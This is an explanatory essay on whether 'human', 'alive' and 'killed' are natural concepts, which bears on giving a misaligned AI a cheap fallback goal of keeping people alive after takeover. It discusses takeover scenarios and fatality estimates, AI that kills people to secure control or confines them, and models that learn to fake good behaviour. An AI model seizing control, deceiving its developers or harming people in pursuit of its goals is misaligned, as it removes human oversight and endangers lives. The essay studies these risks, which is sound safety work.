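# Whether "human", "alive" and "killed" are natural concepts that make human survival a simple goal for an AI

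## Keeping humans alive as a goal for an AI

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned, and many researchers fear that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could take control of the world away from people. Most of their work aims to prevent this. A smaller part is about what could still go right if an AI does take control, and one recurring suggestion is that developers might at least give such an AI a weak preference for keeping humans alive.

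Keeping humans alive looks like a simple goal for an AI because it leaves aside justice, happiness and most of what people argue about. Critics answer that specifying what "keep humans alive" means requires many decisions that depend on what people care about, and that an AI with other priorities would make them differently. Defenders reply with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners converge on roughly the same concepts, including everyday ones. If "human", "alive" and "killed" are such concepts, a capable AI will learn them anyway, and developers need to add little.

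### Why settle for so little

Lukas Finnveden describes one version of the fallback in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals. If alignment proves very difficult and no agreement stops companies from building dangerous systems, some misaligned AIs would still be better to have in charge than others. Finnveden would prefer an AI that has no spite, bargains well with other powerful actors, and cares about people just enough to give them a small utopia while it uses the rest of the universe for its own ends. He thinks this would still be significantly worse than successful alignment.

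The argument that an AI would bother to keep humans alive rests on how few of its resources this would take. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that sparing humans would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. That delay amounts to well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Paul Christiano, in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, puts the figure between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on the environment, on fictional characters or on gods they doubt exist.

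Even if sparing people took few resources, an AI would need some reason to do it. Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would take the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and people would die as a by-product. Greenblatt agrees, provided the AI holds effectively all power. Survival therefore depends heavily on whether the AI has even a tiny preference about people, and estimates of how likely that is vary widely. Greenblatt thinks a small motive to spare them is perhaps 85% likely. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, with a 25% chance of extinction. A reader who replied to him would not put the chance of even a little caring above 10 to 15%. Nobody has data on this, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort.

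A weak preference for keeping humans alive would not protect them from every danger. An AI might kill large numbers of people to make its takeover more likely to succeed, and being willing to use a billionth of its resources to keep them alive would hardly restrain it. If several AIs were racing each other to industrialise, each might find that sparing people would set it back too much.

Finnveden argues that developers who had failed at alignment could still succeed at this because it is a much simpler goal. Nobody would get something as complex as human values into a model without a highly targeted search, but some desire for humans to do well by their own lights could be common under certain training schemes. Researchers could vary the training data, watch which dispositions appear, and choose accordingly. Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*,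 guesses that the values that would get through are those a model picks up early, before it has learned to fake good behaviour, and perhaps those for which it need only learn a pointer to some crisp part of what it already knows. She also cautions that if alignment has failed, its practitioners were probably wrong about how models acquire values and should trust their other predictions less.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) likewise hold in *The importance of AI character* that some values might still pass to misaligned systems. Soares disagrees, because he thinks that making a very capable AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives its own reflection, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

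Some backup plans avoid the dispute about concepts almost entirely. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100, so that a misaligned AI would rather accept a modest payment than gamble on rebellion. This preference concerns resources and probabilities, so it doesn't require a correct concept of a human being, as a survival goal does.

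Finnveden wants the AI to care about people getting what they want, as well as about their survival. Bare survival means only life in the ordinary biological sense, regardless of freedom, health or quality of life. It is a good test because it is the narrower goal. If even bare survival involves many hidden value judgements, the broader goal is very unlikely to involve fewer.

### What the goal contains

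The goal has three main parts. "Human" specifies whom it protects, "alive" specifies the condition they must be in, and "killed" links a death to an agent's action. Anyone who tries to use these words precisely soon has to make choices about what they mean. Greenblatt makes such choices in his footnotes, even though he only wanted to estimate a death toll.

He counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their informed consent so that they become extremely different people, even if their bodies are still alive. Someone who agrees to a brain upload, in which a computer runs a digital copy of the brain, has not died on his definition, even without a body. Both cases depend on consent, which doctors do not check for when certifying a death. He counts humanity as extinct only if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, and he excludes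 cases where people knowingly choose to die out or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

These definitions suit his purpose. Someone writing a goal would have to settle at least four matters of the same sort.

The goal of keeping humans alive might cover only the people alive when the AI takes power, or it might also cover everyone born later. An AI with the narrower goal could satisfy it while preventing all further births.

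A goal of preserving the species would allow an AI to let billions die as long as a breeding population remained, whereas a goal of keeping each person alive would not. The reader who replied to Greenblatt gives a simple example of a goal about each person. The AI loses one unit of value for each living human it kills and gains a thousand from each star it uses for itself. Killing eight billion people would therefore lose it as much value as it would gain from eight million stars. It would give up the solar system to avoid that, but not the whole reachable universe, and it would have no reason to give people anything beyond what keeps them alive and plausibly happy.

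Because people die of old age, a goal of keeping each living person alive with no time limit requires the AI to defeat ageing. An exception for natural deaths would avoid this, but somebody would then have to define "natural".

Keeping humans alive could mean preventing deaths or only not causing them. An AI that must prevent deaths has a reason to stop mountaineering as well as wars, while one that must only refrain from killing can let a famine continue. Greenblatt's main scenario falls between the two, because the AI boils the oceans for industrial reasons and the deaths are a side effect. Most people would call that killing, but a rule against aiming at anyone's death would permit it.

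Whether an upload counts as a living human could also make a thousandfold difference to the resources an AI would need to keep humans alive. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take closer to a trillionth.

### Concepts, core cases and hard cases

A modern AI model learns concepts such as "dog" from data, rather than from definitions that people write into it. Its parameters start as a large set of arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its data well. A model trained to predict millions of sentences does better if some internal pattern becomes active whenever dogs are involved, because that one pattern helps it predict text about barking, leads, vets and muddy floors. A concept in a learned model is a pattern like this, which the model computes once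 and uses in many different predictions. Together, such concepts make up its world model, its picture of how things are and what will happen next.

An ontology is the set of concepts in which a mind represents the world. Two minds with different ontologies can predict equally well. A meteorologist thinks in terms of fronts and pressure systems, but a computer that tracked every molecule of air could forecast the same storm without using either concept.

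An AI can have a concept without pursuing what it stands for, just as a toxicologist can understand poisoning without wanting to poison anyone. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a convenient picture in which an AI has a "goal slot" that is separate from the world model and reasoning that serve whatever goal it contains. Developers could then change the goal without changing the rest. Carlsmith warns that real models may be far messier, with a mix of habits and impulses and no clean line between the system's knowledge and its goals. He suspects humans are somewhere in the middle. The messier the system is, the less it helps developers that the AI has the right concept.

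Concepts also have hard cases, where informed people disagree about whether the concept applies. A healthy adult is a core case of being alive, because all the usual marks are present: the adult breathes, has a heartbeat, digests food and answers questions. Nobody who understands the word "alive" disputes that it applies. A patient whose brain has permanently stopped working while a ventilator keeps the heart beating is a hard case, because some of those marks are present and others are absent. More facts may not settle the disagreement, since two doctors can know everything about the patient's body and still give different answers. Two learners can also agree on every core case but classify the hard ones differently, without anything in ordinary experience revealing the difference.

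### Two measures of complexity

Is "keep humans alive" a simple goal? That depends on what its authors may take for granted.

Computer scientists often measure how complex something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a goal G, this length is written K(G). Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls human values complex in this sense. It argues that if an AI had to be complete as it stands, with no further look at humans, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. The program has no built-in concepts to draw on, so if the machine works with the positions of particles, the program has to define everything else in terms of those positions.

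The other measure, K(G | W), is the length of the shortest program that produces the goal G when it can use the world model W, which contains what a learner already knows.

Defining "tree" in terms of particles would take far more information than specifying it to someone who already has the concept. A tree weighing a tonne contains something like 10^29 atoms, and no two trees arrange them alike. A rule in terms of particles would have to include oaks, pines, saplings and bare winter birches, and exclude telephone poles, ferns and plastic Christmas trees. It would need some account of cells, wood and growth, each also spelled out in particles. No one has written such a rule, and it would be enormous. (A short program might in principle rerun the whole of evolution and pick out the trees, a loophole that the Arbital entry concedes for human values, but no one could ever run it.) But you can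 ask an English speaker for a tree in one word. Webster's unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words, and 2^19 is 524,288, so 19 bits, or 19 yes-or-no answers, are enough to pick out "tree" for someone who already has the concepts.

One inequality relates the measures:

K(G) ≤ K(W) + K(G | W) + a small overhead

A program can always build the world model W first and then pick the goal out of it. For "tree", K(W) accounts for nearly all of the length on the right-hand side, and the learner has to acquire W anyway to predict things.

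In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith estimates what this might mean for a large AI model. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters. The model uses those parameters whether or not it ever pursues honesty, so turning the concept into a goal takes only a pointer that amounts to "go for that". If the model had 2^50 concepts, roughly a thousand trillion, a 50-bit label could pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the label would take up one twenty-billionth of the model.

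Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely heavily on the image of a model looking up concepts in a database, and the figure is best read as a sign of how short the pointer could be. It doesn't measure whether training will produce the right pointer, which is what much of Soares's pessimism is about. The pointer also saves nothing if the learner's ontology lacks the concept.

The tree example also shows a further difficulty. Palms do not thicken each year with new wood as oaks do, so some definitions of "tree" exclude them. If the learner's concept excludes palms and the person asking wanted them included, 19 bits are not enough, because the request also needs a correction. The correction may be short, but whether it is needed depends on what the person wanted a tree for, not on facts about palms.

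Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about people in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that developers might in principle point an AI at human preferences without listing them all, but they expect the right notion of "humanity" to involve many "value-laden concepts". A goal's value content is the part that depends on what people care about, and not on how the world is structured. If a learner already has the concepts "human", "alive" and "killed", how much value content is left in the goal of keeping humans alive?

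## Why a goal of human survival may leave much unsaid

The best-known argument that a short goal can depend on many unstated values is a story about a rescue in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The story involves a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine. Its owner specifies an outcome, and the machine keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. An owner who specified heads and then tossed a coin would always see heads. The pump has only scanners and some pattern-matching software, with no mind and no ability to take instructions in English.

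The owner uses a wheelchair and can't go into a burning building to rescue an elderly mother. The owner holds up a photograph so the software can pick out the mother's body, then sets the pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air, which counts as a success because it moves her away from the centre. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump has a button for regretted wishes, but the pump steers away from any future in which the owner presses that button, and a burning beam kills the owner before that can happen.

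Yudkowsky argues that people don't notice the conditions they attach to a request, because plans that violate those conditions never occur to them. Someone who asks a neighbour to get their mother out of a fire doesn't think to forbid blowing up the house. These conditions are the goal's hidden complexity, and they determine whether the goal's author would accept an outcome that fits its wording. The person asking would want the mother unburned and not traumatised, and would accept the death of the family dog but not of a stranger. Yudkowsky also asks whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer, or two, and what would change if the mother had an illness that would kill her in eighteen months. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

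In a preface from May 2024, he says the essay is about how much an AI's goals would have to contain, however well the AI understands people. He complains that people misread it as a claim that AI could never understand human values.

The story is weaker evidence about survival than about wishes in general. As Yudkowsky points out, the owner asked for distance when what mattered was that the mother go on living. A pump that could take "my mother is alive tomorrow" as its outcome would not have blown up the building, though it might have left her burned or stranded her on a desert island. But some of Yudkowsky's questions are about life itself. He asks whether the rescue has succeeded if the fire crushes her body and a team outside is ready to freeze her head, whether a frozen head is a person, and whether Terri Schiavo was one. Schiavo, an American woman, spent fifteen years in what doctors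 diagnosed as a persistent vegetative state. Recognising every healthy adult as alive would not settle how the device should treat these cases.

### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that an AI choosing among the outcomes that fit a goal would lean systematically towards strange ones, whereas a random choice might often be ordinary. Edge instantiation is the tendency of a strong optimiser to satisfy a goal with an extreme example that the people who set it would not have wanted. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, proposed an AI that learns from pictures to make people smile. Yudkowsky replied that it would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that optimising some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained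 feature to an extreme. For example, an AI that maximised human safety would reduce human freedom to nothing.

The article goes through several obvious repairs, and they fare no better when the goal is to keep humans alive.

Suppose an AI's score rises with the number of living humans, regardless of their size, health or awareness. The same matter and energy can sustain more humans if each one is small, motionless and barely conscious. The highest-scoring plan is therefore to produce a vast number of whichever organisms need the fewest resources and still count as human.

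Capping the score removes the incentive to make more people. The AI now gets 1 if everyone alive today is still alive in a year, and 0 otherwise. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that must have at least four buckets of water in a cauldron and gets no credit for a fifth. It can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron. An AI that guarded eight billion people could always find another small risk to remove. It would take away cars and ladders, then keep people apart, and finally confine them to padded rooms. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* reports a similar example from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, in which machines instructed to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

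The goal's designers could then forbid confinement and drugs. Yudkowsky expects the best remaining plan to be another extreme one, similar to the plan they ruled out. In his example, an AI forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms builds other machines to move the rest. An AI forbidden to lock people up could alter them so that they never want to go out.

They could also settle for any plan with a 99.9% chance of success, but the padded room meets that threshold too. If any stage of the AI's planning favours lower energy use, for example, the AI may well choose the room over leaving people alone.

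This last case is the most relevant to the fallback, which gives the AI only a weak preference for keeping humans alive. Such an AI wouldn't use up galaxies building bunkers. But it could use the matter and energy that people consume for its other goals, so it has a reason to look for the arrangement that satisfies the preference with the least of both. An unconscious body on a drip needs less than a citizen with a house and a car. Researchers disagree about whether real systems would search this hard.

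Yudkowsky also says that edge instantiation assumes human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring plan would be exactly what people wanted. Someone who thinks bare survival is a simple goal can therefore accept the rest of his argument but deny that it applies to survival.

### How small an error is enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes the worry more exact with a mathematical model. The model has a finite set X of possible states of the world. A function f gives the value people place on each state, from 0 to 1, and training gives the AI its own function g. The developers can guarantee only that f and g disagree on at most a share β of the states. As the AI grows more powerful, the states that g ranks highest become increasingly likely. The paper calls g catastrophic if this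 drives the expected value of f down to the lowest available, whatever method of optimisation the AI uses.

If people consider no state perfect, so that f is always below 1, a catastrophic g can pass the developers' check whenever

β ≥ 1/|X|

An AI can therefore cause a disaster by valuing just one state wrongly. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 will crash the trains.

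If people do consider some states perfect, the threshold rises to

β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1)/|X|

because g must now undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue a terrible one. Bare survival looks like this friendlier case, since any state in which everybody lives is a complete success. The improvement may be small, though. Of all the ways to arrange the matter on Earth, almost none include a living person. A less dramatic error can also do harm. If g gives an unconscious body full marks alongside a healthy life, the AI is free to choose either, and its other goals may decide the matter.

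The theorems prove that some function g would pass the check and still be catastrophic. They don't show how likely training is to produce it. Under the theorems, g could be wrong about any state, even one as clear as a train crash, but defenders of natural abstractions expect a learner's errors about "alive" to fall mostly in the hard cases.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, count the information a designer has to supply. The designer has true preferences r\* and sends the AI a message of k bits, from which the AI builds a substitute goal r̂. The length of the message satisfies

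k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the substitute reveals about the true preferences. For an extremely capable AI that pursues outcomes, they prove that under certain conditions a safe goal would need an impractically large number of bits. Incompetence is harmless in their model. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world. They also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

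The result assumes that once the true preferences are fixed, the substitute goal carries no further information about the environment. The AI therefore can't use what it learns about the world to work out what the message means. This matters a great deal for the dispute about concepts, because a short pointer such as "tree" relies on such knowledge. The result is a good estimate of how much designers would have to supply without that help, but it leaves open how much a learned concept of "alive" would help.

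### Soares on a slight concern for weaker agents

In 2023 Christiano and Soares argued about whether an AI might care slightly about people. Christiano pointed out that humans care a little about the preferences of creatures too weak to affect them, and saw no strong reason to think AIs would be different. He called this kindness. Soares called it "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. He granted that existing people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. But he objected that "satisfying their preferences" is badly underdefined.

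Soares gave the example of a baby. An AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether to let it grow up, and the baby has no opinion on that. The same difficulty is less obvious with adults, but what they say they want, what they choose and what they would want after long reflection can all differ. Soares accepted that a capable AI could work out which of these they would endorse, but he thought the AI was unlikely to act on it, because there are so many other ways of being slightly kind. It might grant wishes instead, and only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well.

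Soares did not find humans an encouraging precedent either. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship before giving it what it asked for. Christiano answered that people trying to help someone usually stop when that person objects. Soares was more worried about creatures with inconsistent preferences, who might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

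He had guessed that people would mostly just end up dead, though he was unsure whether to put the probability above 90%. Still, the argument made him somewhat more inclined to expect an AI that keeps existing humans around but warps them in some direction it prefers. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a probability of at least one in a thousand for this outcome, but he did not settle on a final estimate.

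How much this concedes about survival depends on what counts as being killed. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he doesn't count it as sparing anyone if the AI then builds an optimised facsimile of them. Oliver Habryka expected an AI's idea of a human to be an exaggerated ideal. He speculated that for a language model this might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. He thought he would consider few such beings human, though the AI might consider them so. Another reader bet that highly optimised humans would still be people in the ways that matter. Habryka and this reader could agree on every fact about these beings and still disagree about whether humanity had survived.

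### Seven ways to care a little

Yudkowsky and Soares give a longer list of failures in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a huge number of preferences from its training data, including one for "free people getting what they want". The table lists seven things such an AI might do, and its last column shows how each failure would change if the AI's goal were only that humans stay alive.

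| What the AI does | What goes wrong | If humans only have to stay alive |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a small budget | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | The AI has to refuse that wish |
| Separates people and gives each of them limited wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives | They are alive, unless a ruined mind amounts to a death |
| Builds a small world that satisfies every apparent preference | Spite and vengeance fill it with pain | The AI has to prevent murders but not cruelty |
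| Governs by the values of the 2020s | Humanity outgrows them over tens of thousands of years | They are alive |
| Steers the way humanity changes | People turn into something that suits the AI | It depends on whether they are still human |
| Counts all life forms almost equally as people | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get the paradise | A nematode is not a human |
| Digitises everyone's brain | The first to master the simulation rule it permanently | It depends on whether uploads are living humans |

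The two authors offer these as examples, not predictions. They doubt that an AI would get even this far, so the list is evidence that many outcomes fit the phrase, but little evidence of how likely each one is. Narrowing the goal rules out most of them. For example, replacing "people" with "human" is enough to exclude the nematodes.

Their other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably still change it if they could, by getting rid of the mosquitoes that kill children or giving anaesthetic to animals that parasites eat from inside. An AI that liked preserving humans would probably want to change them too. For the same reason, they say, giving an AI some human values is very different from giving it all of them at a low weight. An AI with every human value except a taste for novelty might repeat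 the same best day for ever, though they consider that case implausible.

Horses are a milder example. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the fall in their population after about 1910 at more than 80%, and some of the remaining horses are kept because people love them. The fall would have been steeper if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate, since people who love horses don't necessarily prefer real ones.

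This argument applies to bare survival because it doesn't depend on "what people want" being vague. Suppose an AI wants there to be living humans and also has a thousand unrelated tastes. It can best satisfy all of them with living humans who suit its other tastes, which may mean changing the humans who exist now. Biology can describe each change, but people who care about different things will disagree about how much change it takes before the original humans are gone.

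### Which examples concern survival

In many of these stories everyone survives, including the people in padded rooms or concrete coffins, the baby that never grows up, and the society that repeats one perfect day. An AI could bring about any of these outcomes and fully meet a goal of bare survival. The stories may be good reasons to ask for more than survival, but they don't show that survival itself is hard to specify.

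The examples that still apply depend on what "human", "alive" and "killed" mean. One can ask whether edited people and optimised facsimiles count as human, and whether frozen heads, uploads and permanently unconscious bodies count as alive. It is also disputed whether an AI kills someone when it scans their brain, destroys their body and runs the copy later. Soares says that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would call this death. The AI would have a practical reason to disagree, since uploads take far fewer resources to keep.

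There may also be cases that nobody has thought of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". He can't give a direct example, since a human would have to think of it, so he imagines ants that have set the goals of humans. In one version, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters for the ants but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when an infection wipes out colonies. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the ants. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm.

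Both disasters came from goals about particular tasks, and a plain goal of keeping ants alive would have avoided them. In a later version, the ant hill is sacred, so the humans may not alter it, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it. Conitzer objects that the ants could then never spread to other planets if they needed slightly different hills there. He allows that some would find this arrangement acceptable, and anyone who asks only for survival should agree with them.

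His remaining argument is that new abilities create new hard cases. A doctor in 1800 never had to decide whether a patient with a dead brain and a beating heart was alive, because there were no ventilators.

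## The case that capable learners form these concepts anyway

Defenders of the survival goal can accept that ventilators and brain uploads create hard cases and still argue that a capable AI will already know what a living human is, because it can't predict much about a world full of people without that concept. John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, set out this reasoning in *Alignment By Default* (2020).

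### Why a limited learner has to summarise

A computer model that tracked every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about the trees, but it would have no variable for "tree". It would predict the forest as well as anything could, so predictive power alone can't give a learner the concept.

Yet neural networks trained only to predict data often have a simple internal signal for trees, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. Wentworth notes that this happens across a fair variety of designs and datasets. His explanation is that real networks can't pass around information about every molecule, so they have to keep a short summary.

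Details are worth keeping if they have effects elsewhere. The exact position of each cell in a tree's trunk makes no difference to an observer across a valley, because the random motion of the air in between wipes out that information. The tree's height and species can still matter at that distance. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about a thing that is relevant far away, and if the summary stays much the same whichever distant things the learner wants to predict. In slides on the Topos Institute's website, Wentworth adds that science could not work as it does unless such short summaries were often available.

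His clearest example, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how fast they are moving. Before long, the only facts about the starting state that still help to predict the gas are its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. An alien or a superintelligence would have to rely on the same three numbers, since neither could measure the starting state perfectly.

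Someone once objected to Wentworth that such summaries depend on the learner's goals, and that pressure would be useless to anyone who cared only about the exact position of one particle. He answered that such a person would still need the usual summary, because almost nothing else about the gas's past helps to predict where the particle will be. If concepts such as "alive" work the same way, an AI with very strange goals would still form them.

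People are much more like trees than like a gas, however. A brain can preserve fine detail for decades, so three numbers can't sum up a person as they can a gas. Wentworth's argument for "human" therefore rests on the comparison with trees, which are also messy products of evolution. He thinks "human" summarises what a learner can infer about humans elsewhere from studying one. Someone who has studied a few people can predict that a stranger on another continent has one heart, needs sleep and probably talks. It is hard to see how a capable learner could do without such predictions.

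### What "alive" and "killed" predict

The same reasoning applies to the other parts of the survival goal. Suppose an AI has to predict life in a small town from its emails, camera footage and bank records. If it knows a resident called Anna is alive, it can expect her body to stay near 37°C. It can also expect her to eat today, answer some of her messages, and object if someone takes her car.

When a person dies, many predictions about them change at once. Their body cools and decays, their messages go unanswered, their employer looks for a replacement and their relatives arrange a funeral. An AI without the concept of death would have to learn separately that each of these events tends to come with the others. With the concept, it needs only one variable for whether the person is alive, which changes once for each person and almost never changes back.

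"Killed" supports predictions that "dead" does not. A body may look much the same after a heart attack as after a poisoning, but only the poisoning should lead an AI to expect a police investigation, a trial, frightened neighbours and perhaps a second victim. "Killed" also implies that the victim would have lived longer if the poisoner had acted differently. An AI that can model people's actions and their effects has what it needs to represent this.

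Some of these consequences depend on how people judge a death, but a concept can depend on human opinion and still be natural. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) makes a similar point about laws. People choose their laws and could choose others, but an alien watching the Earth could change those laws only by changing the behavior of a great many people, not by sorting its observations differently. To predict what police and courts will do, it has to represent the laws that people actually follow.

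According to one commenter on Wentworth's work, most civilisations would have the concept of a sphere but would never think of the exact shape of a human body. Any civilisation that dealt with humans, though, would soon have a shorthand for that shape. The survival goal needs convergence only among learners that encounter humans, because the AI learns from human data and has to deal with people.

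### What people value, and their values

*Alignment By Default* estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. Wentworth later said that his essay had explained his view badly. He endorses the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gives trousers, windows and trees as examples of things he cares about, and quantum field fluctuations as an example of something he doesn't.

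He is agnostic about whether human values as a whole are a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between distant cultures. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the 70% figure. Wentworth replied that the figure covered both the hypothesis and the claim about inputs, and that he would now put it at 85% or more. Both numbers are his own judgement, with no calculation behind them.

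Liberty shows the difference between the two claims. People can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about why it matters and how much safety they would give up for it. The concept is an input to their values, while their answers to those questions are part of the values.

Developers who want an AI to keep humans alive have to identify living humans, but they don't have to settle how much a life is worth compared with liberty or justice. The AI would still face trade-offs if it could save only some of the people in danger, but these should be rare because the fallback goal assumes an AI with far more resources than it needs to keep everyone alive.

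### How a few examples can be enough

If learners didn't already share most of their concepts, they would have great trouble teaching each other words. Wentworth and Lorell show how much trouble with a calculation about dogs. A one-megabyte image consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for recognising dogs has to give a yes or a no for each of them, which makes the number of possible rules

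2^(2^8,000,000)

A learner that considered all these rules equally likely would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled images to find the right one, while people usually need one to five. The two researchers conclude that people do nearly all the learning before they hear the word. People have already noticed that certain things form a group, and they only have to learn which group the speaker means.

A learner needs very few labels once its list of candidate concepts is short. Suppose a child has 100,000 candidate concepts, and each scene contains examples of one in a thousand of them. Hearing "dog" in one scene narrows the list to about 100. Hearing it again in an unrelated scene will usually leave only the right one.

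An experiment with infants, reported in Northwestern University's *Infants can use a few labeled examples*, partly supports this account. Researchers showed infants six objects from a category they had never seen. Some infants heard the made-up name "dax" for all six objects, some heard it for only the first two, and some heard no name at all. Infants who heard two labels learned the category as well as those who heard six, but those who heard none failed to learn it, so in this case the word did more than pick out a group they had already noticed. However, these infants had seen only six objects from the category, whereas a child learning the word "dead" has watched living things for years.

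Wentworth uses a similar test as a first check on whether a concept is natural, asking whether people can usually work out what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. "Human", "alive" and "dead" pass easily in everyday life. He says a concept would fail if people used the same word but kept confusing each other, which rarely happens with "dead" outside medicine and philosophy.

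*Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes can't directly make people afraid of death, because each brain learns the concept during life and genes can't specify in advance where it will be. One commenter replied that genes wouldn't need to specify the location. To find the concept of a tree, they could encode the equivalent of a few pictures of trees and connect to whichever neuron responded most strongly. The same approach might help developers find the concept of death inside an AI.

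The commenter thought death would be just as easy to pick out. It follows serious illness and pain, it resembles dreamless sleep, and it leaves other creatures unable to affect anything. None of these descriptions defines death, but together they may fit only one concept in a person's mind. It doesn't matter much if that concept includes ghosts, since even believers must admit that ghosts struggle to do ordinary things that living people do. The post's author remained doubtful, and gave such mechanisms a 4 to 8% chance of explaining a significant part of human mental life.

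AI developers have an advantage over genes, because they can inspect a trained model directly. They could show it healthy adults and skeletons, or accounts of patients before and after death, and look for the signal that separates the living from the dead. But the commenter also accepted that examples don't define a sharp boundary, and that a more powerful AI would probably have stranger concepts. For example, an AI that could calculate a coin's spin and the air currents would not need to treat the toss as random, as people do.

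The boundary matters less if natural concepts are well separated, as Wentworth and Lorell expect. They compare learners to readers choosing books from a shelf that the environment has stocked. Two readers may choose different books, but neither can choose something halfway between two books. If no other natural concept is very close to "alive", specifying it roughly is enough to pick it out.

*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* mentions the weaker possibility that there is a short list of useful concepts rather than a single correct one. That may be a problem for using human survival as a goal. "Has a heartbeat", "has a working brain" and "has a mind running somewhere" are all useful for prediction, and today they apply to almost exactly the same people. An AI that pursued the third could scan everyone's brain, run the minds on computers, destroy the bodies and still meet its goal.

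### The argument in four steps

The full reply to the critics runs as follows:

1. Capable learners in a world with people in it form roughly the same concepts of "human", "alive" and "killed" as people do.
2. A concept that a learner forms for prediction has little value content, because the structure of the world determines it.
3. A goal that uses such concepts needs little further information.
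4. Keeping humans alive is therefore a cheap goal to specify.

Researchers can test directly whether learners converge. Psychologists can compare how children, distant cultures and other animals understand death, and AI researchers can look for the concept inside trained models. Agreement among AIs would not be enough, because they might agree on concepts that people don't use. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right to expect fundamentally alien concepts in the places that matter at 10 to 20%. In that case, Wentworth says, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own idea of "humans" and replace people with something that fitted it but needed fewer resources. If learners do broadly converge, most human concepts have a reasonably short translation into the AI's own.

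The weakest step is probably the claim that predictive concepts have little value content. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth places whales at the edge of both fish and mammals, because they resemble fish in body shape and mammals in their genes. He doesn't think this makes "fish" a poor concept. A biologist can describe the average fish, and the main ways in which fish vary, without deciding exactly which animals count as fish.

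That is good enough for prediction, but an AI that must not kill anyone also has to decide what to do in borderline cases, such as whether to treat a brain-dead patient whose heart is still beating as alive or dead. Doctors and judges have disagreed about this. Mathematical work on when two good predictors must share a concept also bears on whether they must agree about its borderline cases.

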